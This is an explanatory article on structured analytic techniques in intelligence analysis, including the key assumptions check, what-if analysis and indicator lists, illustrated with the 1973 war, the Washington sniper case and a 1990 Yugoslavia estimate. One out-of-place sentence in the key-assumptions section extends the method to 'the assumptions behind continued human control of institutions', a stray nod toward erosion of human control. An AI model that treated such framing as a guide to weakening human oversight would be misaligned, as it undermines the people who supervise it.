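# What-if analysis and structured analytic techniques in intelligence work

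## Why intelligence agencies adopted structured techniques

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures that intelligence analysts follow so that others can see and check their reasoning. In what-if analysis, one such procedure, the analyst supposes that a surprising event has already happened and explains how it could have come about. What-if analysis draws on two other techniques. In a key assumptions check, analysts list and test the premises that must be true for a judgement to stand. An indicator list, drawn up in advance, names observable events that should occur if a given development is under way. American agencies took up such procedures in earnest in the 2000s, after failures in which experienced people had interpreted new information according to old expectations.

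### What an analyst produces

Intelligence analysts mostly produce written assessments for readers in government, whom the agencies call customers. They consider raw reports from spies, satellites and intercepted messages alongside public information, and decide how far to trust each one. *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), by a committee of the National Research Council, described the job as answering customers' questions, giving warnings, and monitoring and assessing events. Little of it is long-range thinking. Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard of RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed analysts across the agencies for *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008) and found that the vast majority of the work was current and tactical.

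An office that covers a country for years develops an analytic line, a settled judgement on the main questions about that country, for instance that the regime is stable or that a neighbour will not attack. The office repeats this line from report to report with small adjustments. The consistency is useful because customers want the agency's view, which should not change with whoever is on duty. But a long-held line also affects how the office interprets new information.

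### How a mind-set works

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, gave the standard account of this problem in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based largely on articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. He argued that everyone comes to a report with expectations. Analysts have a picture of what an army can do, which factions matter and how a leader behaved last time, and this picture lets them make sense of fragmentary information quickly. Heuer called it a mind-set, or mental model, and thought no analyst could work without one.

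People tend to see what they expect to see. They need more and clearer information to recognise something unexpected than something expected. Early impressions persist, and people fit later reports into them. Heuer drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people out-of-focus pictures of ordinary things and slowly sharpened them. Viewers who started with the blurriest version needed a sharper picture to name the object than viewers who started with a clearer one. Heuer thought the first group had formed wrong guesses early and held on to them.

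An analyst who follows a country day by day is in the first group's position. The evidence arrives in small, ambiguous pieces, and each piece is easy to fit into what the analyst already believes. Heuer concluded that gradual change often goes unnoticed for this reason, and that a newcomer to a subject sometimes notices what long-serving colleagues have missed.

Experience therefore protects analysts less than one might hope. The CIA's manual of structured techniques, *A Tradecraft Primer*, warns that experienced analysts may be more prone to the problem because their mental models have served them well before. An agency essay, *Why Bad Things Happen*, argues that sound work on complex issues depends at least as much on managing cognitive bias as on subject expertise. The National Research Council committee cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which foreign-policy specialists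 predicted political developments little better than well-informed lay people.

### Seven assumptions that nobody tested

The CIA bases its case for the techniques on past mistakes. Its primer lists strategic assumptions, from Pearl Harbor to Iraq, that went unchallenged and turned out to be false.

| Year | The assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Japan would avoid all-out war | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor |
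| 1950 | China would not cross the Yalu River into Korea | Chinese troops crossed it that autumn |
| 1962 | The Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba | It shipped them there |
| 1973 | The Arab states were too poorly coordinated for a surprise attack | Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October |
| 1989 | East Germany could not unify with the West against Soviet wishes | The two German states united in 1990 |
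| 1998 | India would not test a nuclear weapon | India tested in May |
| 2003 | Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes | Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion |

The 1973 case shows how such an assumption develops. Israel routed its neighbours in the 1967 war. William Quandt, who was on the National Security Council staff in 1973, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that the earlier war had left an impression of Israeli competence and Arab incompetence. Six years later, according to the introduction to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), the agency's analysts still believed that Arab military inferiority would weigh against an attack.

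A historical paper from the CIA (2012) records that U.S. analysts considered the possibility that Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, might start a war he knew he would lose. They judged that he would not attack, and the agencies' own postmortem in December 1973 called their conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong. The analysts had assumed, without saying so, that a leader who cannot win on the battlefield has nothing to gain from fighting, but Sadat had a good deal to gain politically. Israel's analysts made much the same mistake with better information. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, writes that they had ample signs of Egyptian and Syrian intentions but gave them less weight than a preconception, which he calls by the Hebrew label "Conceptsia".

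Someone had the right idea in 1973, but nothing came of it. A written procedure might prevent that kind of failure, because it would require the office to spend an afternoon taking the idea seriously and asking what Sadat could gain from a war he lost.

The list deserves caution, however, because the CIA chose cases in which an assumption failed and left out those in which an equally untested assumption held. A reader cannot tell from seven failures how often a challenge to the analytic line would have helped and how often it would have raised a false alarm. Hindsight is a further problem because, as the essay *Why Bad Things Happen* points out, critics who already know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done.

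### From linchpins to a directive

The CIA's first organised push for more structured analysis came before Heuer's book. In the 1990s Douglas MacEachin, then head of the agency's Directorate of Intelligence, wanted analysts to state the assumptions on which their arguments depended, which he called linchpins. According to the introduction to Heuer's book, in a passage that Sheen (2023) reproduces in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, he ordered workshops on linchpin analysis for managers and a series of notes on analytic method, and had the directorate track its own performance against the standards. He also urged analysts to pay more attention to alerting policymakers when changing circumstances made an alternative outcome more likely. These measures included, in outline, the key assumptions check and the indicator list.

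Heuer's book then supplied the psychological basis for structured techniques, and the National Research Council committee traced the techniques as a group back to his writings. A reform inside one agency became an obligation for all of them largely because of Iraq.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were either overstated or not supported by the underlying reporting, and blamed failures "particularly in analytic tradecraft". In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that analysts "were too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", a finding consistent with Heuer's work. Treverton and Gabbard of RAND quote it at the front of their study. The CIA held "stand-down" sessions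 on the craft of analysis for analysts and managers, and told them that each one was personally accountable for the quality of the work.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies. It also requires the director's office (ODNI) to "assign an individual or entity" to answer for the quality of finished intelligence, a provision ODNI quotes in *IC Analytic Standards*. That person or body must ensure that the agencies' products are "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", draw on all available sources, and "employ the standards of proper analytic tradecraft".

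ODNI spelled those standards out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015 and 2023. The 2015 text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, applies to every agency in the American intelligence community and sets five standards. Analysis has to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources, and it has to meet nine further standards of tradecraft. Under those nine, analysts

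- describe the quality of their sources,
- explain their uncertainty,
- separate information from assumption and judgement,
- analyse alternatives,
- show why the matter concerns the customer,
- argue clearly,
- explain any change from earlier judgements,
- make accurate judgements, and
- use charts or maps where these help.

Several of these provisions bear directly on what-if analysis and its two companion techniques. Under the heading of objectivity, analysts "must employ reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". The provision on assumptions uses MacEachin's word "linchpin": "Products should state assumptions explicitly when they serve as the linchpin of an argument". Analysts should also explain how a wrong assumption would affect the judgement and, as appropriate, name indicators that would alter the judgement if detected. When major judgements face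 significant uncertainty, or when an improbable event would have large effects, they should "identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses".

ODNI did not, however, prescribe any particular technique, so an analyst can comply fully with the directive without ever running a what-if analysis. The agencies must train analysts in the standards every year and review finished products against them. This gives managers a reason to want visible reasoning, which a structured technique records. A later pilot review from RAND lists greater transparency to customers among the agencies' reasons for promoting the techniques, along with rigour and a lower risk of failure.

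### Twelve techniques in three families

The CIA's primer became the common reference for the procedures. It was in use by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA, published its own *Tradecraft Primer* as a companion for its training courses. The 2009 edition of the CIA's manual describes twelve techniques and groups them by their effect on an argument.

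Diagnostic techniques make an argument, its assumptions or its gaps easier to inspect. The four techniques are the key assumptions check, the indicator list (called "indicators or signposts of change"), a check on the quality of information, and the analysis of competing hypotheses, a matrix in which analysts score evidence against rival explanations.

What-if analysis is one of the contrarian techniques, which directly challenge the current view. Others are devil's advocacy, in which someone builds the best case against a strongly held judgement; Team A/Team B, in which two groups argue from opposing premises; and high-impact/low-probability analysis, which examines an unlikely event that would matter greatly if it happened.

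The third family, imaginative thinking, is meant to produce ideas that nobody in the office has had yet. It consists of brainstorming, outside-in thinking (which starts from broad economic, social or technological forces and works inward to the issue), red team analysis (in which analysts reason as the adversary would) and alternative futures analysis (which develops several scenarios from a few uncertain drivers).

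The three techniques have different roles when combined. A key assumptions check identifies the premises an analytic line depends on, which what-if analysis can then challenge. Once the what-if exercise has produced an account of how a surprise could happen, an indicator list turns that account into things to watch for.

### Puzzles, mysteries and two kinds of success

Treverton and Gabbard of RAND distinguish between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle already has an answer, which someone with the right access could find. Whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2002 was a puzzle. A mystery concerns a future that is still contingent, so no information available today could settle it. In their textbook on the techniques, Heuer and Randolph Pherson similarly distinguish discoverable secrets from mysteries about the direction of events and the intentions of key actors. Sheen (2021) excerpts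 the passage in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*.

Iraq also presented mysteries, such as what Saddam Hussein would do if the United States took a given step. The CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations* uses this example and warns analysts that policymakers insist on being their own analysts of last resort on such unknowable matters. Although better spying can solve a puzzle, the most an analyst can offer on a mystery is a probability and an account of what could push events one way or another.

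Whether a structured technique works depends on its aim, which might be to help analysts be right more often or to leave them less badly surprised. Analysts are less badly surprised by an event if they have thought about it beforehand, recognise it early and have some idea of what to do. ODNI included both aims in Directive 203, under which analysts are to make "the most accurate judgments and assessments possible" and to imagine possible futures "to mitigate surprise and risk".

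An intelligence office can estimate probabilities correctly and still be surprised. Suppose it watches ten unrelated countries and correctly gives each a one-in-ten chance of a coup this year. The chance that no coup occurs in any of them is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. In roughly two years out of three, the office will therefore face at least one coup in a country where it had called a coup unlikely. Greater accuracy cannot remove that surprise, but preparation can reduce the harm, which may be large. Bar observes that when a service meets an event it had never considered possible, its recovery extends far beyond the immediate response.

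The CIA's primer says structured techniques make assessments more sophisticated and more credible, but it does not guarantee accuracy. A CIA paper on anticipating sudden change likewise presents its methods as a supplement to expertise. Some of the obstacles it names have little to do with reasoning. Analysts hold back warnings because they fear crying wolf, being wrong, breaking with the group or annoying their superiors. What-if analysis gives them some protection, because an analyst told to assume a coup, for example, does not have to predict one.

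The aims may also conflict. One of the biases the primer describes is judging an event more probable when it is easy to imagine, and a good what-if exercise makes an event very easy to imagine. Analysts who have spent a morning on a convincing account of a coup may well come out thinking a coup more likely, though they have learned nothing new about the country.

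## The key assumptions check

The key assumptions check gives analysts a way to identify what a judgement depends on, which they need to know before they can work out how it might fail.

### Information, assumptions and judgements

Suppose a satellite photographs forty tanks near a border, and an analyst who sees the photograph writes that the neighbour will not invade this month. The photograph is information, and the analyst's conclusion is a judgement. The judgement also depends on assumptions, which are beliefs the analyst supplied and nobody reported. The analyst may have assumed, for example, that an invasion would need hundreds of tanks, or that the army would call up its reservists first.

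ODNI draws the same distinction in Directive 203. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument", and judgements as conclusions that combine information, analysis and assumptions. Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption if an argument would fail without it or if it fills an important gap in the information, as the belief about reservists does here.

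As people repeat a judgement, it can become an assumption, and eventually colleagues cite it as though someone had observed it. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells its analysts to recheck their information periodically so that assumptions and weak judgements do not come to be treated as fact. Its primer also gives an example of an assumption hidden in a question: "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" Anyone who tries to answer this has already accepted that China will launch the rockets.

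The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, writes in *Analytical techniques* (2013) that people make most of their assumptions without noticing. It adds that some assumptions are really key uncertainties. In these cases, the analyst has treated an open question as settled.

### The four steps

The CIA sets out the check in its primer as four steps.

1. Write down the current analytic line where everyone can see it.
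2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the line to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise, asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Cut the list down to the premises that must be true, and consider what information would show each of them to be wrong.

Writing down the analytic line can reveal that colleagues who have worked together for years hold slightly different versions of it. Listing the premises is harder because the unstated ones matter most. To challenge the premises, the group asks how confident it is in each one and why, what could undermine it, and whether the line would change much if it were false. The group also asks whether a premise could have been true in the past but be less true now. That question is useful when conditions change slowly, and it applies equally to the assumptions behind continued human control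 of institutions.

The last step is to remove premises that the analytic line doesn't need. In the tank example, someone may have listed the neighbouring president's cautious temperament. If the army could not invade this month whatever the president wanted, that premise comes off the list. The remaining list should be short, and each premise should be paired with a possible observation that would count against it. Analysts can then build on the list, as they did in a CIA paper that RAND later reviewed.

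The CIA considers the check most useful at the start of a project, but also recommends one before an office commits to a judgement. The College of Policing places it after the analyst has settled on a most likely scenario. There is a case for doing both, because an early check catches a premise before anyone is strongly attached to it and a later one tests a definite conclusion.

Randolph Pherson, Heuer's co-author, says that about one assumption in four proves unsound when examined carefully. Product on Purpose's *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, an entry in an online library of methods, treats the figure as a practitioner's observation that can't be traced to a study. Knowing the true rate would be useful because a check that rarely overturned an assumption would be hard to justify to a busy office.

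### The Washington sniper

In October 2002 a sniper killed ten people around Washington in about three weeks. Investigators worked from a profile of a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. In its primer, the CIA examines the assumptions behind this profile. The ratings below follow the summary in *Key Assumptions Check*, an online reference page.

| Premise | Confidence | What proved true |
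|---|---|---|
| The sniper is male | Highly likely but not certain | True |
| He is acting alone | Highly likely but not certain | False: he had an accomplice |
| He is white | Likely, with some risk in ruling out others | False: he was black |
| He has military training | Possible, but too weak to exclude untrained suspects | True: John Allen Muhammad had served in the army |
| He is driving a white van | A credible witness, but the suburbs had over 70,000 registered white vans | False: he drove a blue Chevrolet Caprice |

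Three of the five premises were wrong. A profile is correct only if every part of it is correct, so it can be improbable even when each part looks reasonable. ODNI's scale of probability terms does not include "highly likely", but the nearest equivalent, "very likely", means 80 to 95 per cent, and "likely" means 55 to 80. If the premises were independent, those ranges would put the chance that the sniper was male, alone and white between 35 and 72 per cent. Including the premises about the training and the van would lower it further.

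The van is the clearest case of an assumption whose risk outweighed its benefit. Even if the witness had been right, the description would have left police with more than 70,000 vehicles to consider, and by relying on it they risked overlooking every other kind of car.

The example makes the technique look a little better than it is. The CIA published these ratings after the arrests, and nobody knows what a group would have written during the panic. Even with hindsight, the CIA rated the false premise that the sniper was acting alone "highly likely". At best, a check would have stopped police from dismissing a pair like the two men in the blue Caprice. It would not have led police to them, and it would have made the list of suspects longer.

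### What five assumptions do to a probability

The same reasoning applies to any judgement that needs several things to be true at once. Take a judgement J that cannot be true unless five assumptions, A1 to A5, are all true. Whenever J is true, all five hold, so J cannot be more probable than the five together:

P(J) ≤ P(A1 and A2 and A3 and A4 and A5)

Suppose the group is 90 per cent sure of each assumption. If the five are independent, the right-hand side is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, so the judgement has at most a 59 per cent chance of being true. If the judgement is only 90 per cent probable even when all five assumptions hold, its overall probability falls to 53 per cent.

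The assumptions may not be independent, which would change the ceiling. Each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If no two can be false together, the chance that one of them is false is 50 per cent, so the ceiling is 50 per cent. If they are either all true or all false, the chance that they are false is 10 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent.

| How the assumptions fail | Highest possible probability of J | ODNI's term |
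|---|---|---|
| Never two together | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| Independently | 59% | Likely |
| Always together | 90% | Very likely |

The assumptions behind an analytic line often come from one picture of an adversary, so several may well be wrong together. That raises the ceiling above 59 per cent, but it also means that one mistake about the adversary can invalidate most of the argument.

Suppose the office has reported J as "highly likely", meaning at least 80 per cent. If the assumptions are independent and each is held at 90 per cent, J can rest on only two of them, which give a ceiling of 81 per cent. A third lowers the ceiling to 73 per cent. To keep all five and still say 80 per cent, the office would have to be nearly 96 per cent sure of each one, and to say 95 per cent it would have to be 99 per cent sure. An office that is less sure than that should choose a weaker word or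 show that the assumptions are linked. If Pherson's one in four were the true failure rate, five independent assumptions would all hold only 24 per cent of the time.

The word "cannot" is too strong, because an assumption may be necessary to the office's argument without being necessary to the truth of its conclusion. The neighbour with forty tanks might stay at home because its president has fallen ill, regardless of what its army needs for an invasion. If J has a 95 per cent chance when all five assumptions hold and a 50 per cent chance when one or more fails, its overall probability is about 77 per cent, well above the supposed ceiling. So the group has to ask of each premise whether the conclusion could be true without it. If it could, the premise still deserves watching but does not belong in the multiplication.

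A critic who dislikes a judgement can also abuse the method by repeatedly dividing its assumptions into smaller ones and rating each at 90 per cent. The defence is to estimate the probabilities afresh after each split. If an assumption rated at 90 per cent consists of two independent and equally likely parts, each part must be about 95 per cent probable, and their combined probability is still 90 per cent.

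### Israel's "Concept" in 1973

The Yom Kippur War is a harder test than the sniper case, because the people who made the mistake could have recited their premises. Israeli military intelligence, which had charge of the national estimate, held a theory of Egyptian behaviour that Israelis later called the Concept:

- Egypt would go to war only for a large campaign to regain territory in Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967.
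- Egypt would not attempt this until it could offset Israel's air superiority and strike deep inside Israel, with advanced aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles from the Soviet bloc.
- Egypt had not yet acquired the weapons it needed.
- Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

It followed that war was improbable. The theory drew on reliable secret information, and it seemed to have proved correct several times before.

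During 1972 Anwar Sadat changed his plan. He decided to fight a limited war to take part of Sinai and start a political process to recover the rest, which he could do with his existing equipment and improved air defences. The new plan made the premise about Egypt's aim false and the premise about deep strikes irrelevant. The premise about Syria remained true but did not help Israel, because Egypt and Syria attacked on the same day.

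Analysts tracked the question that was easiest to check, whether Egypt had the aircraft and missiles, and the answer reassured them. Sadat's aim was harder to observe, but they understood his forces fairly well and could have asked, without any new source, what kind of war those forces were already able to fight. Zvi Zamir, who headed the foreign intelligence service Mossad, later said he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. In a check, analysts could also have compared Syria's deployments with Egypt's and considered what the two armies might do together. Several weeks before the war, King Hussein of Jordan had warned Israel's prime minister of a joint attack.

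Israel's leaders also assumed that if the Concept was wrong, they would find out in time. Zeira told the state inquiry after the war that he had counted on certain excellent sources as insurance against his analysts' mistakes. These included secret listening devices inside Egypt. Historians and former officers contend that he refused to switch the devices on earlier because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to risk losing them. Zeira disputed this. The devices ran for a few hours several days before the war and picked up no special sign of an attack, which decision-makers took as another reason to stay calm.

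Zeira had therefore done much of the fourth step of the check. He knew the theory and had decided what evidence would overturn it. If his critics are right, he then put off collecting that evidence because he believed the theory. On the night of 4 October, Israel intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Zeira testified that this troubled him and that he could not clearly explain it, but he kept to the Concept.

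A list of premises would probably have helped him little that week. A check in late 1972 would have had a better chance of helping if someone had asked whether Egypt's aim had changed in the previous two years and had looked for the answer. Even then, to be safe, someone besides the person who held the theory would have needed a say in when to test it.

### When everyone shares the assumption

A group can list only the assumptions that somebody in it notices. If every member believes the same thing, nobody is likely to raise it, and the group may finish the exercise more confident than it began. The CIA asks analysts for their unstated premises, but this instruction does not help them notice those premises. The College of Policing suggests that the check may work better in a group because more people bring more perspectives. That reasoning holds for a mixed group but applies much less to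 colleagues who have read the same reports for years.

A key assumptions check usually includes outsiders. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* cites a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson in which the first step is to gather a group that includes outsiders. The group then sorts its assumptions into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

Richard Shryock, the American official who had led the agencies' postmortem on the 1973 war, made a fuller case for outsiders in a memo the following year. James Marchio (2023) describes the memo in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*. Shryock wanted a reviewer who did not share the analysts' preconceptions, feel the pull of their consensus or read every scrap of current intelligence. He thought the reviewer's different perspective would matter more than knowledge of the subject.

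The events of 1973 give this idea mixed support. Intelligence officers in Israel's navy and its Northern Command interpreted the Egyptian and Syrian movements as preparations for war. They had not seen all the most sensitive reports, so they did not depend on them. But their assessments did not reach the leaders of military intelligence, so these outsiders could not correct the leaders' view.

American analysts were outsiders too, and they made the same mistake of assuming that a leader would not start a war he expected to lose. A joint report of 4 October, excerpted by Marchio, judged major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". In its bulletin of 6 October, the day of the attack, the CIA wrote that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. An outsider helps only if they do not share the faulty assumption, and nobody can select reviewers on that basis because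 nobody has yet noticed the assumption.

Rotating the reviewers is a partial remedy. A permanent reviewer gradually learns to see the subject as the office does, while new reviewers bring different experience. If each had a one-in-five chance of spotting the shared assumption, the chance that at least one of five would spot it is 67 per cent. That figure again holds only if their chances are independent, and people from the same profession will share some blind spots. New reviewers will also raise questions that the office settled long ago, and its analysts may stop listening.

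A language model might be a cheap reviewer. *Key Assumptions Check* describes an experiment in which Scott Roberts used GPT-4, now an old model, to extract the assumptions from a finished report on North Korean IT workers. It produced about thirty, of varying quality. Because the model received the report in pieces, it often missed evidence elsewhere in the report that bore on the assumptions it had listed. A model that reads the whole report at once should make fewer mistakes of that kind. Roberts's experiment did not test whether such a model would notice an assumption that an entire profession takes for granted.

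American officials considered creating a formal body of challengers in 1974, and most disliked the idea. Some told the internal study that a person playing devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for national estimates, objected that majorities are sometimes wrong but it would be rash to assume they always are. The study found that managers were most willing to accept the versions that would change least. In February 1975, the head of the CIA received a compromise proposal under which a senior officer would argue the dissenting case on unusually important papers. Marchio found no record that the CIA head acted on it.

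Israel created such a body after the war, when its military intelligence set up a Review Department, widely known as the Devil's Advocate. The department's head has reported directly to the director since the mid-1980s. The department was still operating in early 2023, a few months before Hamas surprised Israel in October. That one failure does not show how many errors the department had caught in the preceding decades, and Israelis still argue about how much it contributes.

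## What-if analysis, step by step

In its primer, the CIA recommends what-if analysis when analysts with a strong mind-set have ruled out an event, or when they are confident in a forecast that depends on limited information or untested assumptions.

The central step is to assume that the event happens and ask how. An analyst who puts the chance of an event at 3 per cent has little reason to work out the details, so the office never learns whether the estimate was well founded. When everyone treats the event as settled for an afternoon, sceptics can contribute too, because they know the obstacles best and can best explain what would have had to happen to remove them.

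Heuer recommended the same shift in his 1999 book for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, calling it "thinking backwards". He observed that analysts are often surprised that they can construct a plausible route to an event they had thought unlikely.

### The nine steps

Suppose an oil-exporting country fixes its currency to the dollar, and the office that follows the country expects the rate to hold. The central bank has large dollar reserves, and the president has staked his reputation on the policy. The primer's method would work roughly as follows.

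1. State the conventional line: the government will keep the fixed rate through next December.
2. Assume the event: it is 1 December, and last night the government let the currency fall.
3. Choose a trigger: in March the price of oil fell by a third.
4. Build a chain of argument, using logic as much as evidence: oil income drops, the central bank sells dollars to support the currency, savers notice and buy dollars too, and the reserves run low.
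5. Think backwards from the event and say what must have occurred at each stage.
6. Look for other pathways to the same event.
7. Derive indicators, such as a widening gap between the official price of a dollar and the price on the street.
8. Weigh the consequences of each pathway, good and bad.
9. Monitor the indicators at regular intervals.

By thinking backwards, analysts find things that they miss when reasoning forwards. In the forward version, the reserves run low and the devaluation seems to follow by itself. Working back from 30 November, the analysts have to explain why the cabinet gave up that night. Ministers would presumably have done so only if they had nowhere else to get dollars. But a rich neighbour lent them money in the last crisis, so this time the neighbour must have refused, and the analysts need a reason for the refusal. The neighbour did not appear in the forward chain.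 The office can now find out whether the two governments are still on good terms, which it might never have thought to ask.

Looking for a second pathway protects the office against watching the wrong indicator. A new finance minister who wants cheaper exports might persuade the president to devalue while the reserves are still full. Analysts who had imagined only a shortage of dollars would keep checking the reserves and feel reassured until the devaluation happened. Israel's analysts were falsely reassured in much the same way in 1973, when they watched for aircraft that Sadat's new plan did not require.

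The two pathways also have different consequences. If the minister devalues by choice, the government still has dollars to pay for imported grain. If the government has run out of dollars, bread may become scarce as well as expensive. In both cases, importers with dollar debts go bankrupt and farmers who sell abroad do well.

Analysts should be restrained in choosing a trigger. The CIA suggests events such as a leader's death, a natural disaster or an economic shock, which make the story easier to believe. But a dramatic enough trigger can explain almost any outcome, and then analysts learn little about the country from the exercise. If they begin with the president's assassination, they may never examine the neighbour's loan. With an ordinary trigger, they have to look harder for weaknesses that already exist.

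### Similar methods

People often confuse what-if analysis with several other techniques in which analysts also imagine something they do not expect. The table shows each technique applied to the fixed exchange rate.

| Method | Starting point | What the office would write |
|---|---|---|
| What-if analysis | An unexpected event has happened | How the government came to devalue, by one or more pathways |
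| High-impact/low-probability analysis | An unlikely event would matter greatly | What a devaluation would do to banks, food prices and the president's hold on power |
| Devil's advocacy | The office's judgement is wrong | The best case, on present evidence, that the government will devalue |
| Pre-mortem | The office's own plan or judgement has failed | Why the forecast failed, for instance because the office trusted the central bank's figures |
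| Backcasting | A future that somebody wants | What the government must do, year by year, to reach a stable floating currency |
| Alternative futures analysis | A few uncertain drivers | Four scenarios, from dear or cheap oil combined with a strong or weak president |

What-if analysis is most similar to high-impact/low-probability analysis, and the CIA treats the difference as one of emphasis. Analysts using the high-impact/low-probability technique focus on what an event would do, whereas those doing a what-if accept that it would matter and go straight to how it could arise. A March 1991 CIA paper on how a civil war in Yugoslavia might run illustrates the emphasis on consequences. It covers the army splitting along ethnic lines, communal violence, large flows of refugees and fighting that spreads to neighbouring countries. In it, the CIA also noted that the main pan-European security body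 was not set up to deal with conflicts inside a state. A what-if on the same war would have been mostly about how the war began.

A devil's advocate argues for a claim and can lose the argument, whereas someone doing a what-if doesn't claim that the event is likely or unlikely. In a pre-mortem, analysts look for causes of failure in their own work as well as in the world, so they might mention a rushed deadline or a missing expert, which don't belong in an account of how the government devalued. Backcasting also reasons backward from an outcome, but one that somebody wants, so its stages are things to do, while the stages of a what-if are mostly things to watch for.

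Alternative futures analysis examines several outcomes. The National Intelligence Council's *From "National Communism" to National Collapse* (2006), a collection of declassified American estimates, contains an early example. In July 1971, analysts set out four possible futures for Yugoslavia, then led by the communist Josip Broz Tito. They thought the country would most likely remain united, independent and non-aligned. The worse possibilities included a contested secession by Croatia and a total disintegration with civil war. In a what-if analysis, they would have assumed that one of these, probably the disintegration, had happened and explained in detail how it came about.

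### Yugoslavia in October 1990

The CIA's own example of a what-if also concerns Yugoslavia. It is a boxed passage in *Yugoslavia Transformed*, a national intelligence estimate dated 18 October 1990. Such estimates give the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, and the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the CIA, issued this one in their name.

In 1990, ten years after Tito's death, the US National Intelligence Estimate "Yugoslavia Transformed" forecast that the federation of six republics would cease to function as a federal state within one year and would probably dissolve within two. The Communist Party was in disarray, and much of the country thought the army served the Serbs. The estimate predicted that economic reform would not save the federation and that Serbia, the largest republic, would block the looser confederation that Slovenia and Croatia wanted. It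 also predicted a long armed uprising by Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia, and serious violence between ethnic groups elsewhere, but called a full-scale war between republics unlikely.

Since the main judgement was break-up, the surprising outcome was survival. In a box headed "An Unlikely Outcome", the drafters called the possibility of muddling through "very low" and then described what it would look like. Memories of the civil war that Yugoslavs had fought during the Second World War, and fear of another, would bring Serbs and Croats to a compromise. It would have these main terms:

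- The republics would keep their existing borders and recognise one another as sovereign.
- They would share a foreign ministry, a seat at the United Nations, a central bank and a currency.
- Each republic would raise its own taxes, control its own internal security, guarantee the rights of its minorities and hold a veto over the confederation's actions.
- A joint general staff would plan for all the armed forces but command them only in wartime.

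The drafters added that only the Serbs could make such a confederation possible, and that Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, was the key figure. They noted that some observers thought he was under pressure to try, because refusing would give his opponents the leverage to remove him.

The box falls well short of the primer's method. It includes a motive, a pivotal person and a detailed picture of a surviving Yugoslavia, but no trigger, dated stages, second pathway or indicators. A reader would have learned very little about how Yugoslavs could reach that outcome, which is the main thing a what-if should explain.

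A fuller what-if analysis could have drawn much of its material from elsewhere in the same estimate. It would assume that the republics had signed a confederal agreement in the autumn of 1991, then work backwards. Serbia's leaders must have accepted that the Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia would live outside their control. The estimate said that no Belgrade leadership could lightly do this, so something must have made it bearable. Serbian voters might have turned to a more moderate party, but that looks doubtful because the estimate found that nearly all the opposition parties were at least as nationalist as Milošević or had adopted his rhetoric. Or Croatia might have offered its Serb minority guarantees that the minority believed.

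With the second possibility in mind, an analyst can watch for a serious offer of autonomy from Croatia's government in Zagreb, and a policymaker can press for one. The offer might never have come, and Serbia might have rejected it. But the exercise would at least have moved the discussion from a list of shared institutions to a decision that particular people could make within months.

Analysts had only recently come to see survival as the unlikely outcome. For 42 years, according to the National Intelligence Council, American analysts had judged that Yugoslavia would stay together. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) describes how the 1990 estimate came to differ. Its first draft concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through because they, and especially the army's officers, feared collapse too much to allow it. Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer for Europe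 who had commissioned the estimate, had just visited Belgrade. He found this unpersuasive and gave the job to a new drafter. If the first draft had been kept, the natural what-if would have been break-up. Instead, the box gave the rejected draft's main idea, that fear of the alternative would hold the country together, as the reason it might survive.

### The what-if that nobody wrote

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, eight months after the estimate. In April 1992 Serbia and Montenegro formed a new federation, which the drafters had also thought probable. The old Yugoslavia had broken up within the two years they had forecast.

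Treverton and Miles consider the judgements remarkably accurate overall, but they identify two connected errors. The drafters expected an uprising in Kosovo to tie down Serbia's forces. No uprising broke out, so those forces were free to fight elsewhere, and the country slid into civil war faster than the drafters had foreseen. Treverton and Miles also fault the estimate for missing Bosnia's central role. The drafters had called Bosnia the greatest threat of large-scale violence between Serbs and Croats, but they concentrated on Kosovo.

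The estimate therefore contained two outcomes that its drafters thought unlikely, survival and full-scale war between republics. They wrote the box about survival, but the war was the outcome that occurred.

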